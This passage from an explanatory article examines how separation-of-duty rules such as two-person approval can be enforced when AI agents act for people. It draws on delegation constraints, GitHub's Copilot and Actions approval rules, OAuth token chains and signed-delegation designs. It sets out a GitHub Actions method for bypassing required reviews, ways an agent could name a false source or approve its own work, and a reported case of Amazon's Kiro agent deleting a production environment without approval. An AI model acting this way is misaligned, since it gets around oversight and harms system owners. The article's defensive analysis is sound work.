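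The problem is often manageable in practice because its difficulty depends mainly on the number of steps, which is usually small. If all the constraints require different users, Wang's algorithm runs in O(*k*<sup>*k*+1</sup>*n*) time, where *k* is the number of steps and *n* is the size of the whole input. A step that at least *k* users may perform can always be assigned to someone who has no other step, so the algorithm has to search only among the steps with fewer candidates. Adding "same user" constraints still leaves the problem manageable for small *k*. Wang proves that the problem becomes W[1]-hard when constraints use relations the organization defines itself, such as "no conflict of interest". This is strong evidence that no algorithm can then confine the exponential growth to the number of steps.

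Even so, general-purpose solvers can be fast enough. Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, generated artificial workflows on the boundary between solvable and unsolvable, where the problem is hardest. Their best combination of solver and formulation handled workflows with 50 steps and 500 users in a median time of under a minute. With the number of steps fixed at 18, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

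Dynamic enforcement also produces much smaller problems than these, because each step adds at most two users to the list. A two-step check involves at most four participants, so there are at most 16 possible assignments. NP-completeness is therefore not a good reason to reject the method.

A better reason is that the software acts only after the last step. It can reverse a database entry, but it cannot recover a payment that has left the bank or an email an agent has sent. The company would have to run the calculation before the first step it cannot undo.

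The method also checks what the participants could have done, which may differ from what they did. Suppose that Treasurers may dispatch checks too. A1 prepares a check and A2 approves it, both for Alice, and then Carol mails it. The list now contains Alice and Carol, who could have prepared and approved the check themselves, so the software confirms it. This satisfies Wang and colleagues' definition of security, which concerns only what a group can do. But the company wanted a second Treasurer to review the check, and Carol only mailed it.

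### Source-based enforcement

Source-based enforcement avoids both problems by testing each step before it happens. When user *u* asks to perform step *s*, she must present a pair ⟨*u<sub>o</sub>*, *r*⟩, which names the role *r* she wants to use and its source *u<sub>o</sub>*. The software allows the step only if it passes three tests:

1. The pair is valid. Either *u* is the source and is a member of *r*, or *u<sub>o</sub>* has granted or transferred *r* to *u*.
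2. Role *r* has the permission to perform *s*.
3. The step violates no constraint between *s* and a step that somebody has already performed.

The software then records both *u* and *u<sub>o</sub>*, so that it can compare them with the parties at later steps.

In this system, a constraint has the form ct⟨*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, *ρ*, *i*⟩, where *ρ* is the required relation and *i* is the type of constraint, 1 or 2. Let *u* and *u<sub>o</sub>* be the performer and source of one step, and *u′* and *u′<sub>o</sub>* those of the other. The two types are:

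- **Type-1 (sources only):** (*u<sub>o</sub>*, *u′<sub>o</sub>*) ∈ *ρ*.
- **Type-2 (sources and performers):** (*u*, *u′*), (*u*, *u′<sub>o</sub>*), (*u<sub>o</sub>*, *u′*) and (*u<sub>o</sub>*, *u′<sub>o</sub>*) are all in *ρ*.

For the two-Treasurer rule, *ρ* is ≠. A Type-1 constraint then requires two different sources. A Type-2 constraint also requires that nobody involved in one step, as performer or source, be involved in the other. (Other authors use "type-1" differently. In *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018), it covers an ordinary constraint between two steps, with no reference to delegation.)

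Ordinary workflow software compares only the performers, *u* and *u′*. Recent designs for AI systems contain similar rules. *ContextNest* (2026), which governs the documents that AI agents may rely on, does not let the author of a document version publish it. If the system compared only names and treated Alice's agents A1 and A2 as separate parties, A1 could write a version and A2 could publish it.

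The table compares the three checks. The first three cases concern the two-Treasurer rule. The last case is a bank example from Wang and colleagues. Alice has the role for the first step and Bob has the role for the second, but Alice is busy, so she lends Bob her role.

| Case | Performers | Sources | Name-only | Type-1 | Type-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 prepares and A2 approves, both for Alice | A1, A2 | Alice, Alice | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
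| A1 prepares for Alice, then Alice approves | A1, Alice | Alice, Alice | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| S prepares for Alice, then approves for Carol | S, S | Alice, Carol | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Bob uses Alice's role, then his own | Bob, Bob | Alice, Bob | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

All three checks allow the case the company wants, in which A1 prepares a check for Alice and Carol approves it herself.

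Type-1 constraints also stop the other evasions. When Alice transfers her role to Bob and takes it back, both steps have Alice as their source. When two employees pool their roles, the steps have different sources, which violates a constraint requiring the same source.

The drawback is that the company must rebuild the part of its workflow software that evaluates constraints. After that, Wang and colleagues expect almost no delay, because the software only has to make a few comparisons at each step.

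### Choosing between Type-1 and Type-2

Replacing a name-only check with a Type-1 constraint closes the gaps in the first two rows of the table but allows the last two cases, which the old check refused. In the bank example, Bob performs both steps himself. Wang and colleagues accept this because Alice chose to let Bob act for her, and the two could have completed the task together without delegation. But Alice may never have seen the transaction, so a company that wants two different people to do the work needs a Type-2 constraint.

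A Type-2 constraint also finds conflicts that the software misses if it compares only performers with performers and sources with sources. Suppose Carol stands in for Alice and prepares a check with Alice's role. Carol's agent, C1, then approves it with Carol's role. The performers are Carol and C1, and the sources are Alice and Carol. Each pair differs, so the software detects the conflict only when it compares the performer of the first step with the source of the second, both of whom are Carol.

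Enforcing the rule this way makes absences harder to cover. If Alice has prepared a check and Carol falls ill, Carol can lend her role to Bob, but not to Alice or to an agent that helped prepare the check. Wang gives a similar example in which the right substitute for an absent employee depends on who performed the previous step. Automatic substitution can therefore choose the wrong person. According to Wang, IBM's Tivoli Identity Manager passed an overdue task to the employee's supervisor, who might not be the right substitute.

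Type-2 constraints also suit some relations better than others. If a Type-2 constraint requires two steps to have the same performer, all four parties must be the same person, so no agent can perform either step using delegated authority. A Type-1 constraint would let Alice do the first step and A1 do the second on her behalf. If the relation is "no conflict of interest", the company would have to decide what counts as a conflict for an agent. The simplest answer is probably that agents share the conflicts of the people they work for.

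Neither type of constraint helps if the performer names the wrong source. Suppose agent S has the Treasurer role from both Alice and Carol. Alice prepares a check and tells S to approve it, and S names Carol as its source. The performers are Alice and S, and the named sources are Alice and Carol, so a Type-2 constraint is satisfied. The software has confirmed that Carol delegated the role to S, but not that S is using it on her behalf. A human delegatee could make the same false statement, but an agent might do it by mistake or because Alice instructed it to. The system therefore needs evidence of the source that S cannot choose.

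### Why testing the sources is enough

Wang and colleagues prove that source-based enforcement meets their definition of security. They need to prove this only for Type-1 constraints, because any run that satisfies a Type-2 constraint also satisfies the Type-1 version.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a group completes a workflow with delegation although it could not have done so without. Take the record of who performed each step, and replace every performer with the source of the authority used. The new record shows a way to complete the workflow without delegation, for two reasons:

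- **Each source had authority for the step.** A source who performed the step herself was already a member of the role in the initial state, because delegation never gives anyone an original membership she did not start with. A source who lent the role must also have been a member, because nobody can lend a role she does not belong to.
- **The sources satisfy every constraint.** The software tested the constraints on exactly these people when the steps took place.

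Only members of the group could delegate, so all the sources belong to the group. The group could therefore have completed the workflow without delegation, which contradicts the assumption.

In the check example, if A1 prepares the check on Alice's behalf and C1 approves it on Carol's, the substitution records Alice as the preparer and Carol as the approver. If A1 prepares it and A2 approves it, both on Alice's behalf, the substitution records Alice in both roles, which the constraint forbids.

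If A1 holds the Treasurer role through a standing account, it counts as its own source, so both types of constraint would still let Alice approve a check that A1 prepared on her instructions. The company could fix this by barring standing accounts from steps that a separation-of-duty rule covers, or by recording a responsible person for each account and treating that person as the source.

### Extending the check to chains

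Wang's dissertation suggests how to relax the assumption that a delegatee cannot delegate further. The software would record each delegation chain and treat the first delegator as the source, and some constraints could also include the parties in between. Wang gives no exact rules or proof for chains, so what follows extends the method and is not a published result.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) provides convenient notation. It writes a chain as *C* = ⟨*p*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>*⟩, where *p*<sub>0</sub> is a human and every later party received its authority from the one before. The root *p*<sub>0</sub> is the source and *p<sub>n</sub>* is the performer. If Alice performs a step herself, the chain is just ⟨Alice⟩. Let *C* be the chain behind the preparation of a check, and *C′* = ⟨*p′*<sub>0</sub>, …, *p′<sub>m</sub>*⟩ the chain behind its approval. The company could use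 either of two rules:

- **Different roots:** *p*<sub>0</sub> ≠ *p′*<sub>0</sub>.
- **Separate chains:** *p<sub>i</sub>* ≠ *p′<sub>j</sub>* for every *i* and *j*, so that no party appears in both chains.

When chains have at most one hop, these rules are the Type-1 and Type-2 constraints for ≠. In longer chains, the second rule also covers the agents in the middle, such as a shared orchestrator. If orchestrator S has sub-agent A3 prepare a check with Alice's authority and sub-agent A4 approve it with Carol's, both the roots and the performers differ. Software that applied a Type-2 constraint only to the two ends of each chain would therefore accept this, even though S is in both chains.

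| Preparation | Approval | Different roots | Separate chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice → A1 → A3 | Alice → A2 | Refused | Refused |
| Alice → S → A3 | Carol → S → A4 | Allowed | Refused |
| Alice → S → A3 | Carol | Allowed | Allowed |
| Alice → A1 → A3 | Carol → C1 | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule of separate chains can be inconvenient. If a company runs all its agents through one orchestrator, no two agents can split the steps of a check between them, so a person must perform at least one step herself. The company may want that for approving payments, but it might prefer the rule of different roots for low-risk work.

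The substitution argument still works with longer chains if the root *p*<sub>0</sub> replaces the performer *p<sub>n</sub>* of each step. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is an original member of the role and no party passes on more authority than it has, the permission that *p<sub>n</sub>* used was one of *p*<sub>0</sub>'s own. The roots satisfy the constraint because the software compared them. They also belong to the group, since each either performed the step or made the first delegation. The group could therefore have completed the workflow without delegation. The rule of separate chains includes the comparison of roots, so the same argument applies to it.

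The argument holds only if the software requires the root to be an original member and enforces narrowing at every hop. Without narrowing, a sub-agent could use a permission that its root never had. The argument also requires that no agent hold an administrative role that lets it appoint new original members while the workflow runs.

All the authority for a step must also come from a single root. Suppose approving a large check requires one permission to approve it and another to release the money. Alice has the first, Carol has the second, and S has borrowed both. Neither Alice nor Carol could have performed the step alone, so nobody can replace S in the record. The software should refuse the combination, or the company should divide the step in two.

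Comparing the chains takes little computation, since two chains of four parties each require 16 comparisons. Some systems already read the whole chain at each use. Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, for example, verifies every hop from the performer back to the original token, including its signature and whether anyone has revoked it. To enforce the rule, AgentCap would also need to connect the original token to a person and keep the preparation step's chain until somebody approves the check. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes separate lines of work on tying agents to the people they represent and on tracking what has happened during execution, both of which a comparison of chains would need.

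### Whether a shared agent gives two independent judgments

A Type-1 constraint allows S to prepare a check for Alice and approve it for Carol. This is reasonable if each woman examined the check and S only carried out their decisions. If neither woman examined it, a mistake S makes when preparing the check is likely to recur when S approves it.

Research suggests that repeated answers from one model tend to have similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors on questions that call for a numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. With a correlation of 0.91, 30 answers from one model provide about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. The models were small, and approving a payment is a different task from estimating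 a number, but the result is a reason not to count S twice.

Restarting S between the two steps may not help much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. When the model that wrote a piece also reviewed it, it scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The difference was not statistically significant.

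Using a different model for the second review looked more promising. Two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by that other model, so the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer, not a different one. The study is also weak evidence for any particular percentage, because Song lacked the raw output of the same-model reviews and developers have since replaced the models with more capable ones.

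Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and among more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear effect of model family in its smaller models. Using another developer's model for the approval step is therefore sensible, but the company should not assume that the model's opinion will be fully independent.

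This problem also affects cases that pass the strictest check. A1 and C1 work for different people and can have entirely separate chains, but if they run on the same model, one forged invoice may deceive both. Giving two copies of S different names would satisfy a Type-2 constraint without making their judgments more independent. The constraints establish only which parties took part, so the company has to assess separately how alike their reasoning is.

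*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer adds real value only if it differs from the model that did the work and can compare the result with an external specification. The paper is about code, but the argument also applies to payment approvals. The approver should get the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank details from the company's own files, not from the preparing agent. Even if a forged invoice looks genuine to every model, it may not match an order.

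A human approver needs those records too. If Carol approves the check herself but reads only a summary that S wrote, the software will detect two separate chains even though her decision depends on the agent that prepared the check.

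## Two-person approval at GitHub and Amazon

GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, lets a project require that one person write a change and another approve it, much like the two-Treasurer rule. Software can now take part in both steps, so GitHub has revised its rules several times. Amazon had a simpler problem in December 2025. According to press reports, an AI agent disrupted a service because nobody had to approve its changes.

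### Required approvals

A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code. Other developers can read the change, comment on it and approve it before someone merges it into the project. Administrators can require a certain number of approvals before anyone can merge. Such rules typically do not let developers review their own changes, according to *CI/CD Bot should not be able to approve a code review*, a guide by the security company Xygeni to one weakness in these rules.

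Suppose Alice and Carol are now developers on the same project, which requires one approval. Each can approve the other's changes but not her own. As with the checks, both have the same permissions, and the separation applies case by case.

### A workflow that approves its author's change

GitHub Actions is a service that runs programs automatically, for example to test a change when someone opens a pull request. GitHub calls these programs workflows. They are called "Actions workflows" here to distinguish them from the workflows discussed so far. Developers define an Actions workflow in a file stored with the project's code, and a "permissions" entry in that file sets what the workflow may do.

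In October 2021, Omer Gil and colleagues at the start-up Cider Security published a way to avoid review by editing that entry, as the security news site The Daily Swig reported. Palo Alto Networks' *Required reviews can be bypassed using GitHub Actions* describes the same weakness, which works roughly like this:

1. Alice writes a change that she wants nobody to examine.
2. She also writes an Actions workflow with permission to approve pull requests.
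3. She opens a pull request, and the Actions workflow approves it.
4. GitHub counts the approval, because it comes from Actions and not from Alice.
5. Alice, or the Actions workflow itself, merges the change.

Alice could already approve other people's changes, so she needed only a second identity to satisfy the two-person rule, and she could create one by editing a file. An attacker who had taken over a single developer's account could do the same. Gil told The Daily Swig that nearly any organization was vulnerable because Actions came installed by default, even where nobody used it.

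GitHub paid Cider Security for the finding and let the company publish it before a fix was ready. In January 2022, GitHub introduced a setting that controls whether Actions can approve pull requests. GitHub said the setting protects against a user merging a change that no other user has reviewed. But it left approvals by Actions on by default to avoid breaking customers' existing workflows. An organization therefore remained exposed until an administrator turned those approvals off, although The Daily Swig described the loophole as closed.

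The setting also applies to every Actions workflow. Once an administrator turns off approvals by Actions, GitHub rejects even those from a workflow that Carol maintains and Alice cannot change. Testing the source of each approval would be more precise, but GitHub would first have to decide whether the source is whoever wrote the workflow file, whoever last edited it or whoever triggered the run. For deployments, which put finished code into use, GitHub chose the last of these and lets administrators bar the person who triggered a deployment from approving it.

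### Changes that Copilot writes

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, an AI agent earlier called the Copilot coding agent, takes a task from a developer, writes the code, opens a pull request and asks the developer to review it. The pull request's author is @copilot. If GitHub compared only the names of author and approver, the developer could request a change and approve it without anyone else having to see it.

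During the public preview of its Copilot agent, GitHub told developers that they could not approve a pull request they had started by assigning Copilot an issue (a written task or bug report). GitHub later changed the rule slightly. According to its *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks Copilot for a pull request may now approve it, but her approval does not count toward the required number, so someone else must approve it too.

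This rule checks the source of a change. Alice and @copilot are different names, but the change came from Alice's request, so GitHub treats her approval much as it would treat an approval of her own code. In source-based enforcement, this matches a Type-1 constraint, which requires the two steps to have different sources. With one required approval, a change needs two people whether Alice writes the code or asks Copilot for it.

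GitHub can apply the rule because it records who asked Copilot for a change. Two GitHub announcements from June 2026 describe where users can see that record. *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) explains that a search for Alice's pull requests also returns the ones Copilot opened at her direction, so an auditor can find everything she has written or requested with one query. *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) reports that release notes now credit the developer "with @copilot" instead of @copilot alone.

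GitHub states the rule only for the person who asked for the pull request, but a reviewer can also ask Copilot for changes by mentioning @copilot in a comment. If Carol does this and then approves the result, she has approved code that she requested, and possibly nobody else has read it. A project could require a fresh approval from a third person after any reviewer has given Copilot instructions.

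The rule may not extend to other agents. GitHub bills the review of a Copilot-written change to the human co-author where it can, but bills reviews of other bots' changes to the organization, which suggests that it treats Copilot differently. If another company's agent opens pull requests under its own bot account, GitHub may have no requester to exclude from approving them. An agent that impersonates Alice is less of a problem, because its pull requests carry her name and the ordinary ban on self-approval applies.

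Copilot can also propose changes to the files that define GitHub Actions workflows. By default, workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button, and GitHub advises that person to check the workflow files especially carefully. This step protects against a misbehaving agent, but it does not require a second developer, because the person who clicks may be the one who asked Copilot for the changes.

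GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that has let administrators remove even this step since March 2026. GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot might then gain write access to the project. If the organization also lets Actions approve pull requests, Copilot could in principle submit a change together with an Actions workflow that approves it, so administrators should consider the two settings together.

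### Copilot as the reviewer

Copilot can also review code, but until recently its reviews had no effect on separation of duty. In July 2026, GitHub still told users that Copilot left only comments and that its reviews did not count toward the required number of approvals.

In August, GitHub extended automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent, whose pull requests had previously received only a limited automatic review. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that Copilot could submit an approval that counts. The feature is off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organization or a single project, and can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. New commits (saved changes to the code) cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

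GitHub does not say, in either its overview of code review or its user guide, whether Copilot's approval can count for a change that Copilot wrote. It might count, because Copilot now gives its own agent's pull requests a full review, and GitHub says that an approval counts "the same way a teammate's approval would". The agent and the reviewer also appear under different names, @copilot and copilot-pull-request-reviewer, so a check of names alone would let the approval through. But GitHub already excludes the requester's approval, and it may also exclude Copilot's approval of Copilot's changes without documenting it. An organization that depends on the answer should try it in a test project before turning approvals on.

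| Who wrote the change | Who approves it | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | No |
| Alice | An Actions workflow that Alice wrote | By default in January 2022, yes |
| Copilot, at Alice's request | Alice | No |
| Copilot, at Alice's request | Carol | Yes |
| Alice | Copilot | Only if administrators allow it |
| Copilot, at Alice's request | Copilot | GitHub does not say |

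In the fifth row, Alice writes a change and Copilot approves it. A project that requires one approval can then merge the change although Alice is the only person involved. GitHub's 2022 setting was meant to prevent that outcome, but here an administrator has chosen to allow it, and Alice did not write the program that approves her work. A source-based check might still reject the approval. If Alice requested the review, she is arguably the source of both steps. If a project setting triggered it automatically, the reviewer is closer to a standing account with no person behind it.

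Alice may also have some influence over the reviewer. A project can contain instruction files for Copilot's reviews. In July, Copilot read them from the branch that the change would be merged into, so a new instruction had no effect until somebody merged it. Copilot now reads them from the branch that contains the proposed change, which GitHub says lets developers test new instructions before merging them. When Copilot's approval counts, Alice or an agent working for her can change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that she wants approved.

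According to GitHub, Copilot does not review certain dependency files, such as package.json. These files list the outside code that a project uses, so a malicious edit could do serious harm. Administrators who let Copilot approve changes should probably exclude both the dependency files and the instruction files from the paths it may approve.

GitHub's November 30 post *More agents, fewer blind spots* estimates that Copilot's reviews find 57%, 61% or 67% of the real issues in a change, depending on the level of review (reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, 2026). GitHub compared Copilot's findings with issues that people or other agents identified. This leaves out problems that everyone missed, so the true shares are probably lower. The post gives no matching figure for human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether Carol would do better.

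GitHub also found that mixing models helps. On its own benchmark, at $3 per pull request, two different models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the better single-model option. This modest gain fits the earlier evidence that different models share many errors. GitHub advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review. The simplest way to guarantee a second person is to leave Copilot's approvals off wherever the two-person rule matters and use its comments to help Carol.

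### The Cost Explorer outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage in Cost Explorer, the service customers use to track their AWS spending. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, and Amazon disputed much of its account. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes both versions.

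Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them that engineer's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. Employees also described another outage involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

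Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, not AI. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorization before it acts unless the user configures it otherwise. Amazon also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

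The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, since both imply that the engineer's role gave Kiro the permissions it needed to do the damage. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The permissions would have allowed it, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to delete the whole environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but one incident can't establish whether they are.

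The incident is weaker evidence that delegation defeats separation of duty. According to the Financial Times, Kiro acted with its operator's full permissions, which is at least close to impersonation. But the changes went ahead without any approval, so nobody used Kiro to supply a false second one. A Type-1 or Type-2 constraint compares two steps, and here there was only one. Neither account explains why the usual approval did not apply. The narrower lesson is that an agent given all of its operator's permissions also receives any exemption from review that the operator has, intended or not.

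By default, Kiro asks the person using it for authorization. This can stop an agent from surprising its operator, but it would not have filled the gap because it involves no one else. Mandatory peer review does involve someone else, provided that "peer" means another person. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether it meant production access for an agent. If a second agent run by the same engineer qualified, the new rule would have the weakness that GitHub's requester rule was designed to prevent.

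In March 2026, a briefing note for a meeting at Amazon's retail business about recent outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it (Fortune, 2026). A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes works only if the company can identify those changes. If an agent works under an engineer's name, the company has to rely on the engineer to report the agent's involvement.

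### Signs of each failure

An administrator could have noticed the Actions weakness before anyone exploited it by checking a setting. Palo Alto Networks and Xygeni both sell software that checks for the weakness, and both rate it high severity. The clearest sign in the records is a merged pull request whose only approval comes from Actions, particularly if the same person wrote the change and the Actions workflow that approved it.

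For Copilot, an auditor can search for the pull requests that Alice wrote or requested and check who approved each one. Any merged without another person's approval need an explanation. GitHub's *Copilot-reviewed pull request merge metrics now in the usage metrics API* (2026) describes separate counts of merged changes that Copilot reviewed and merged changes that it created. The auditor cannot tell from these totals how many changes Copilot both created and reviewed, so individual pull requests still have to be examined. GitHub also reports the median time to merge a change that Copilot wrote. If large changes routinely merge within a few minutes, the human reviewers are probably not reading them.

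At Amazon, comparing the permissions of the engineer's role with those the job required would have shown early on that the role had too many, with or without an AI tool. A second sign would have been a series of production changes with no recorded approver. An auditor can check for missing approvers even when an agent acts under its operator's name, because the check doesn't depend on whether the engineer or Kiro made the change.

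## Carrying and recording the source through a chain of agents

GitHub can discount Alice's approval of a change that Copilot wrote for her because GitHub runs the agent, records who asked for the change and counts the approvals. Few companies have one system that does all this. Their payment software may come from one supplier and their agents from another, and a request to prepare a check may pass through several agents. The payment software can compare the sources of two steps only if each request carries trustworthy information about its source.

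### A token for Alice, A1 and a sub-agent

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define OAuth token exchange, the closest thing to an established way of sending that information. A program sends the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, a subject token for the party it is acting for. It can add an actor token for itself. The server returns a new token, which can identify both parties. Suppose Alice asks A1 to prepare a check and A1 gives the job to a sub-agent, A3:

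1. Alice signs in, and A1 receives a token with Alice as its subject.
2. A1 sends the server this token along with its own. The new token has Alice as subject and A1 as actor.
3. A1 passes the new token to A3 with the job. A3 sends it to the server along with its own token and receives a token for the payment software.

Without some technical fields, the last token would look roughly like this:

```
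{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "prepare_check",
  "act": {
    "sub": "A3",
    "act": { "sub": "A1" }
  }
}
```

Each entry is a claim. The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, "aud" identifies the software that should accept it, and "scope" lists what it permits. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, Alice, who is the source. The outermost "act" claim identifies the current actor, A3, who is the performer. The "act" claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor, A1. Each further hop adds a layer on the outside, so the earliest agent is the most deeply nested.

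*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a company gateway that works this way. It controls access to tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. The most common configuration mistake in that design is to check whether the first token was meant for the gateway, when it was meant for the agent.

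If an agent omits the optional actor token, the new token has no "act" claim, and the agent impersonates its user. If shared agent S prepares a check this way for Alice and approves it for Carol, the payment software receives one token for Alice and one for Carol, neither of which identifies S. A Type-1 constraint still works because it compares only sources, but a Type-2 constraint, which also compares performers, fails without warning. A company that relies on Type-2 constraints should therefore have its server refuse exchanges by agents that omit the actor token.

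A token can also contain a "may_act" claim, which identifies a party that may act for the subject. If Alice's token names A1 in this claim, the server can refuse an unknown agent that has obtained a copy of the token. But the claim only identifies the party, so it cannot hold its own expiry time, for example. It also suits sub-agents poorly, because A3 may not exist yet when the server issues Alice's token.

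Token exchange also does not stop S from naming the wrong source, since an agent with valid tokens from both Alice and Carol still chooses which one to present. The company can reduce this risk by issuing a separate token for each task, so that S can use Carol's authority only for what she asked it to do. If Carol asked S to approve check 1041, her token would contain that number, and the payment software would reject the token for check 1042.

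### Which parties the payment software may consider

Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision to allow a request only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". In the example, the payment software may take Alice and A3 into account, but not A1.

How much this matters depends on the rule the company wants to enforce:

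| Rule | Claims it compares | Does the standard allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, or different roots | "sub" | Yes |
| Type-2, applied to the two ends of each chain | "sub" and the outermost "act" | Yes |
| Separate chains | "sub" and every "act" | No, if a chain has more than one agent |

A Type-2 constraint in its original form is compatible with the standard because Wang and colleagues assumed a single hop. Problems arise when the chain includes intermediate agents. For example, an orchestrator's sub-agents might prepare a check for Alice and approve it for Carol. The orchestrator appears in both tokens, but only as an earlier actor, so payment software that follows the standard must ignore it and allow the check.

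An auditor may still use the earlier actors to look for shared agents afterwards. The company's workflow software can also keep its own record of each delegation and base its decision on that record instead of the nested claims. This takes more work, but the software has to store information about the preparation step anyway, since the token that arrives with the approval contains nothing about who prepared the check.

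There is good reason for caution about earlier actors, although Jones and colleagues don't discuss it. They leave the security properties of the tokens to each deployment and do not require A1 or S to sign anything. Nobody can alter the token once the server has signed it, and in that sense the gateway paper is right to call the nested claims a complete, cryptographically bound delegation trail. But if the server recorded a hop that never took place, its signature would protect that mistake too. As *Bounded Agents* points out, recording a chain also does not narrow the authority that passes along it.

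### Signing every hop

According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey from April, no widely deployed token format carried a delegation chain that a service could verify cryptographically. Several research designs do. *HDP* (2026) proposes one and contrasts it with token exchange, which produces a new token at each hop and needs an authorization server that the agents can reach. HDP keeps one token and adds an entry to it at each hop, and anyone with the token can verify the whole history offline.

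Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, presents a similar design in more detail. An AIP token for a delegation chain consists of blocks:

- The person or system that starts the chain signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a spending limit, a maximum depth and an expiry time.
- Each agent that delegates adds a block and signs it with its own key. The block identifies the delegator and delegatee, states the purpose and can only narrow the permissions.
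- The agent that does the work may add a final block with the result and the cost.

The service that receives the token checks every signature, then checks that no block widens the permissions and that the chain is within its limits. With five delegations, these checks took less than a millisecond and the token was about 2,200 to 2,450 bytes long. In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds, which is too small a delay to justify leaving the chain unsigned.

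AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test, but there were only six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. The two it missed, delegating beyond the maximum depth and delegating without a stated purpose, break rules that only AIP defines. The test shows that the software enforces its own rules, but it didn't include two agents acting for one person.

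AIP also has two weaknesses as evidence of a human source. The first signer may be a system, as in one of Prakash's examples, where an orchestrator starts the chain, so a company would have to require that a person start it. Also, an orchestrator generates the key for any short-lived sub-agent it creates. It could keep a copy and sign as the sub-agent, so two different signatures do not prove that two separate parties took part.

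In *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a central service, instead of the agents, checks each delegation and signs a token for it. The service is conventional software, not a language model. Each token includes a hash of the previous token, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered that token. The first delegator must be a human user, so an auditor can follow the hashes from any action back to that person, as long as the service has kept the tokens.

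Patil tested the design on 516 scenarios for US government agencies. It stopped all 150 attacks and raised no false alarms. The design also checks whether each subtask still serves the user's original purpose, but this check caught only 3 of 23 harmful subtasks that attackers had carefully reworded. The record of who delegated to whom does not depend on this check, so an auditor can rely on the record even when the stated purposes are false.

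In Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, the policy engine signs the original token and the delegating agent signs each hop. Checking a three-level chain back to the original token takes about 0.15 milliseconds. That token has 13 fields, including the agent, action, resource and session, but none for a person. So AgentCap can prove that A3's authority came from A1, but not that A1 was working for Alice.

| Design | Who signs a hop | Where the chain starts | What the evaluation measured |
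|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | The delegating agent | A person or a system | Speed, token size and six kinds of attack |
| SentinelAgent | A central service | A person | Detection of attacks in 516 scenarios |
| AgentCap | The delegating agent | An agent | Speed, attacks through malicious text, and attempts to widen or reuse authority |

None of the three designs compares the chains behind two steps. If A1 prepares a check and A2 approves it, both acting for Alice, each chain is valid and each design would accept both requests. SentinelAgent seems the easiest to extend, because its chains already start with a person and one service keeps all the tokens, but everything would then depend on that service. With AIP, the payment software could do the comparison if it kept the first token until somebody approved the check.

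### Drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received several proposals on agent delegation. These are Internet-Drafts, which expire after at most six months unless renewed. The IETF says they should be cited only as work in progress.

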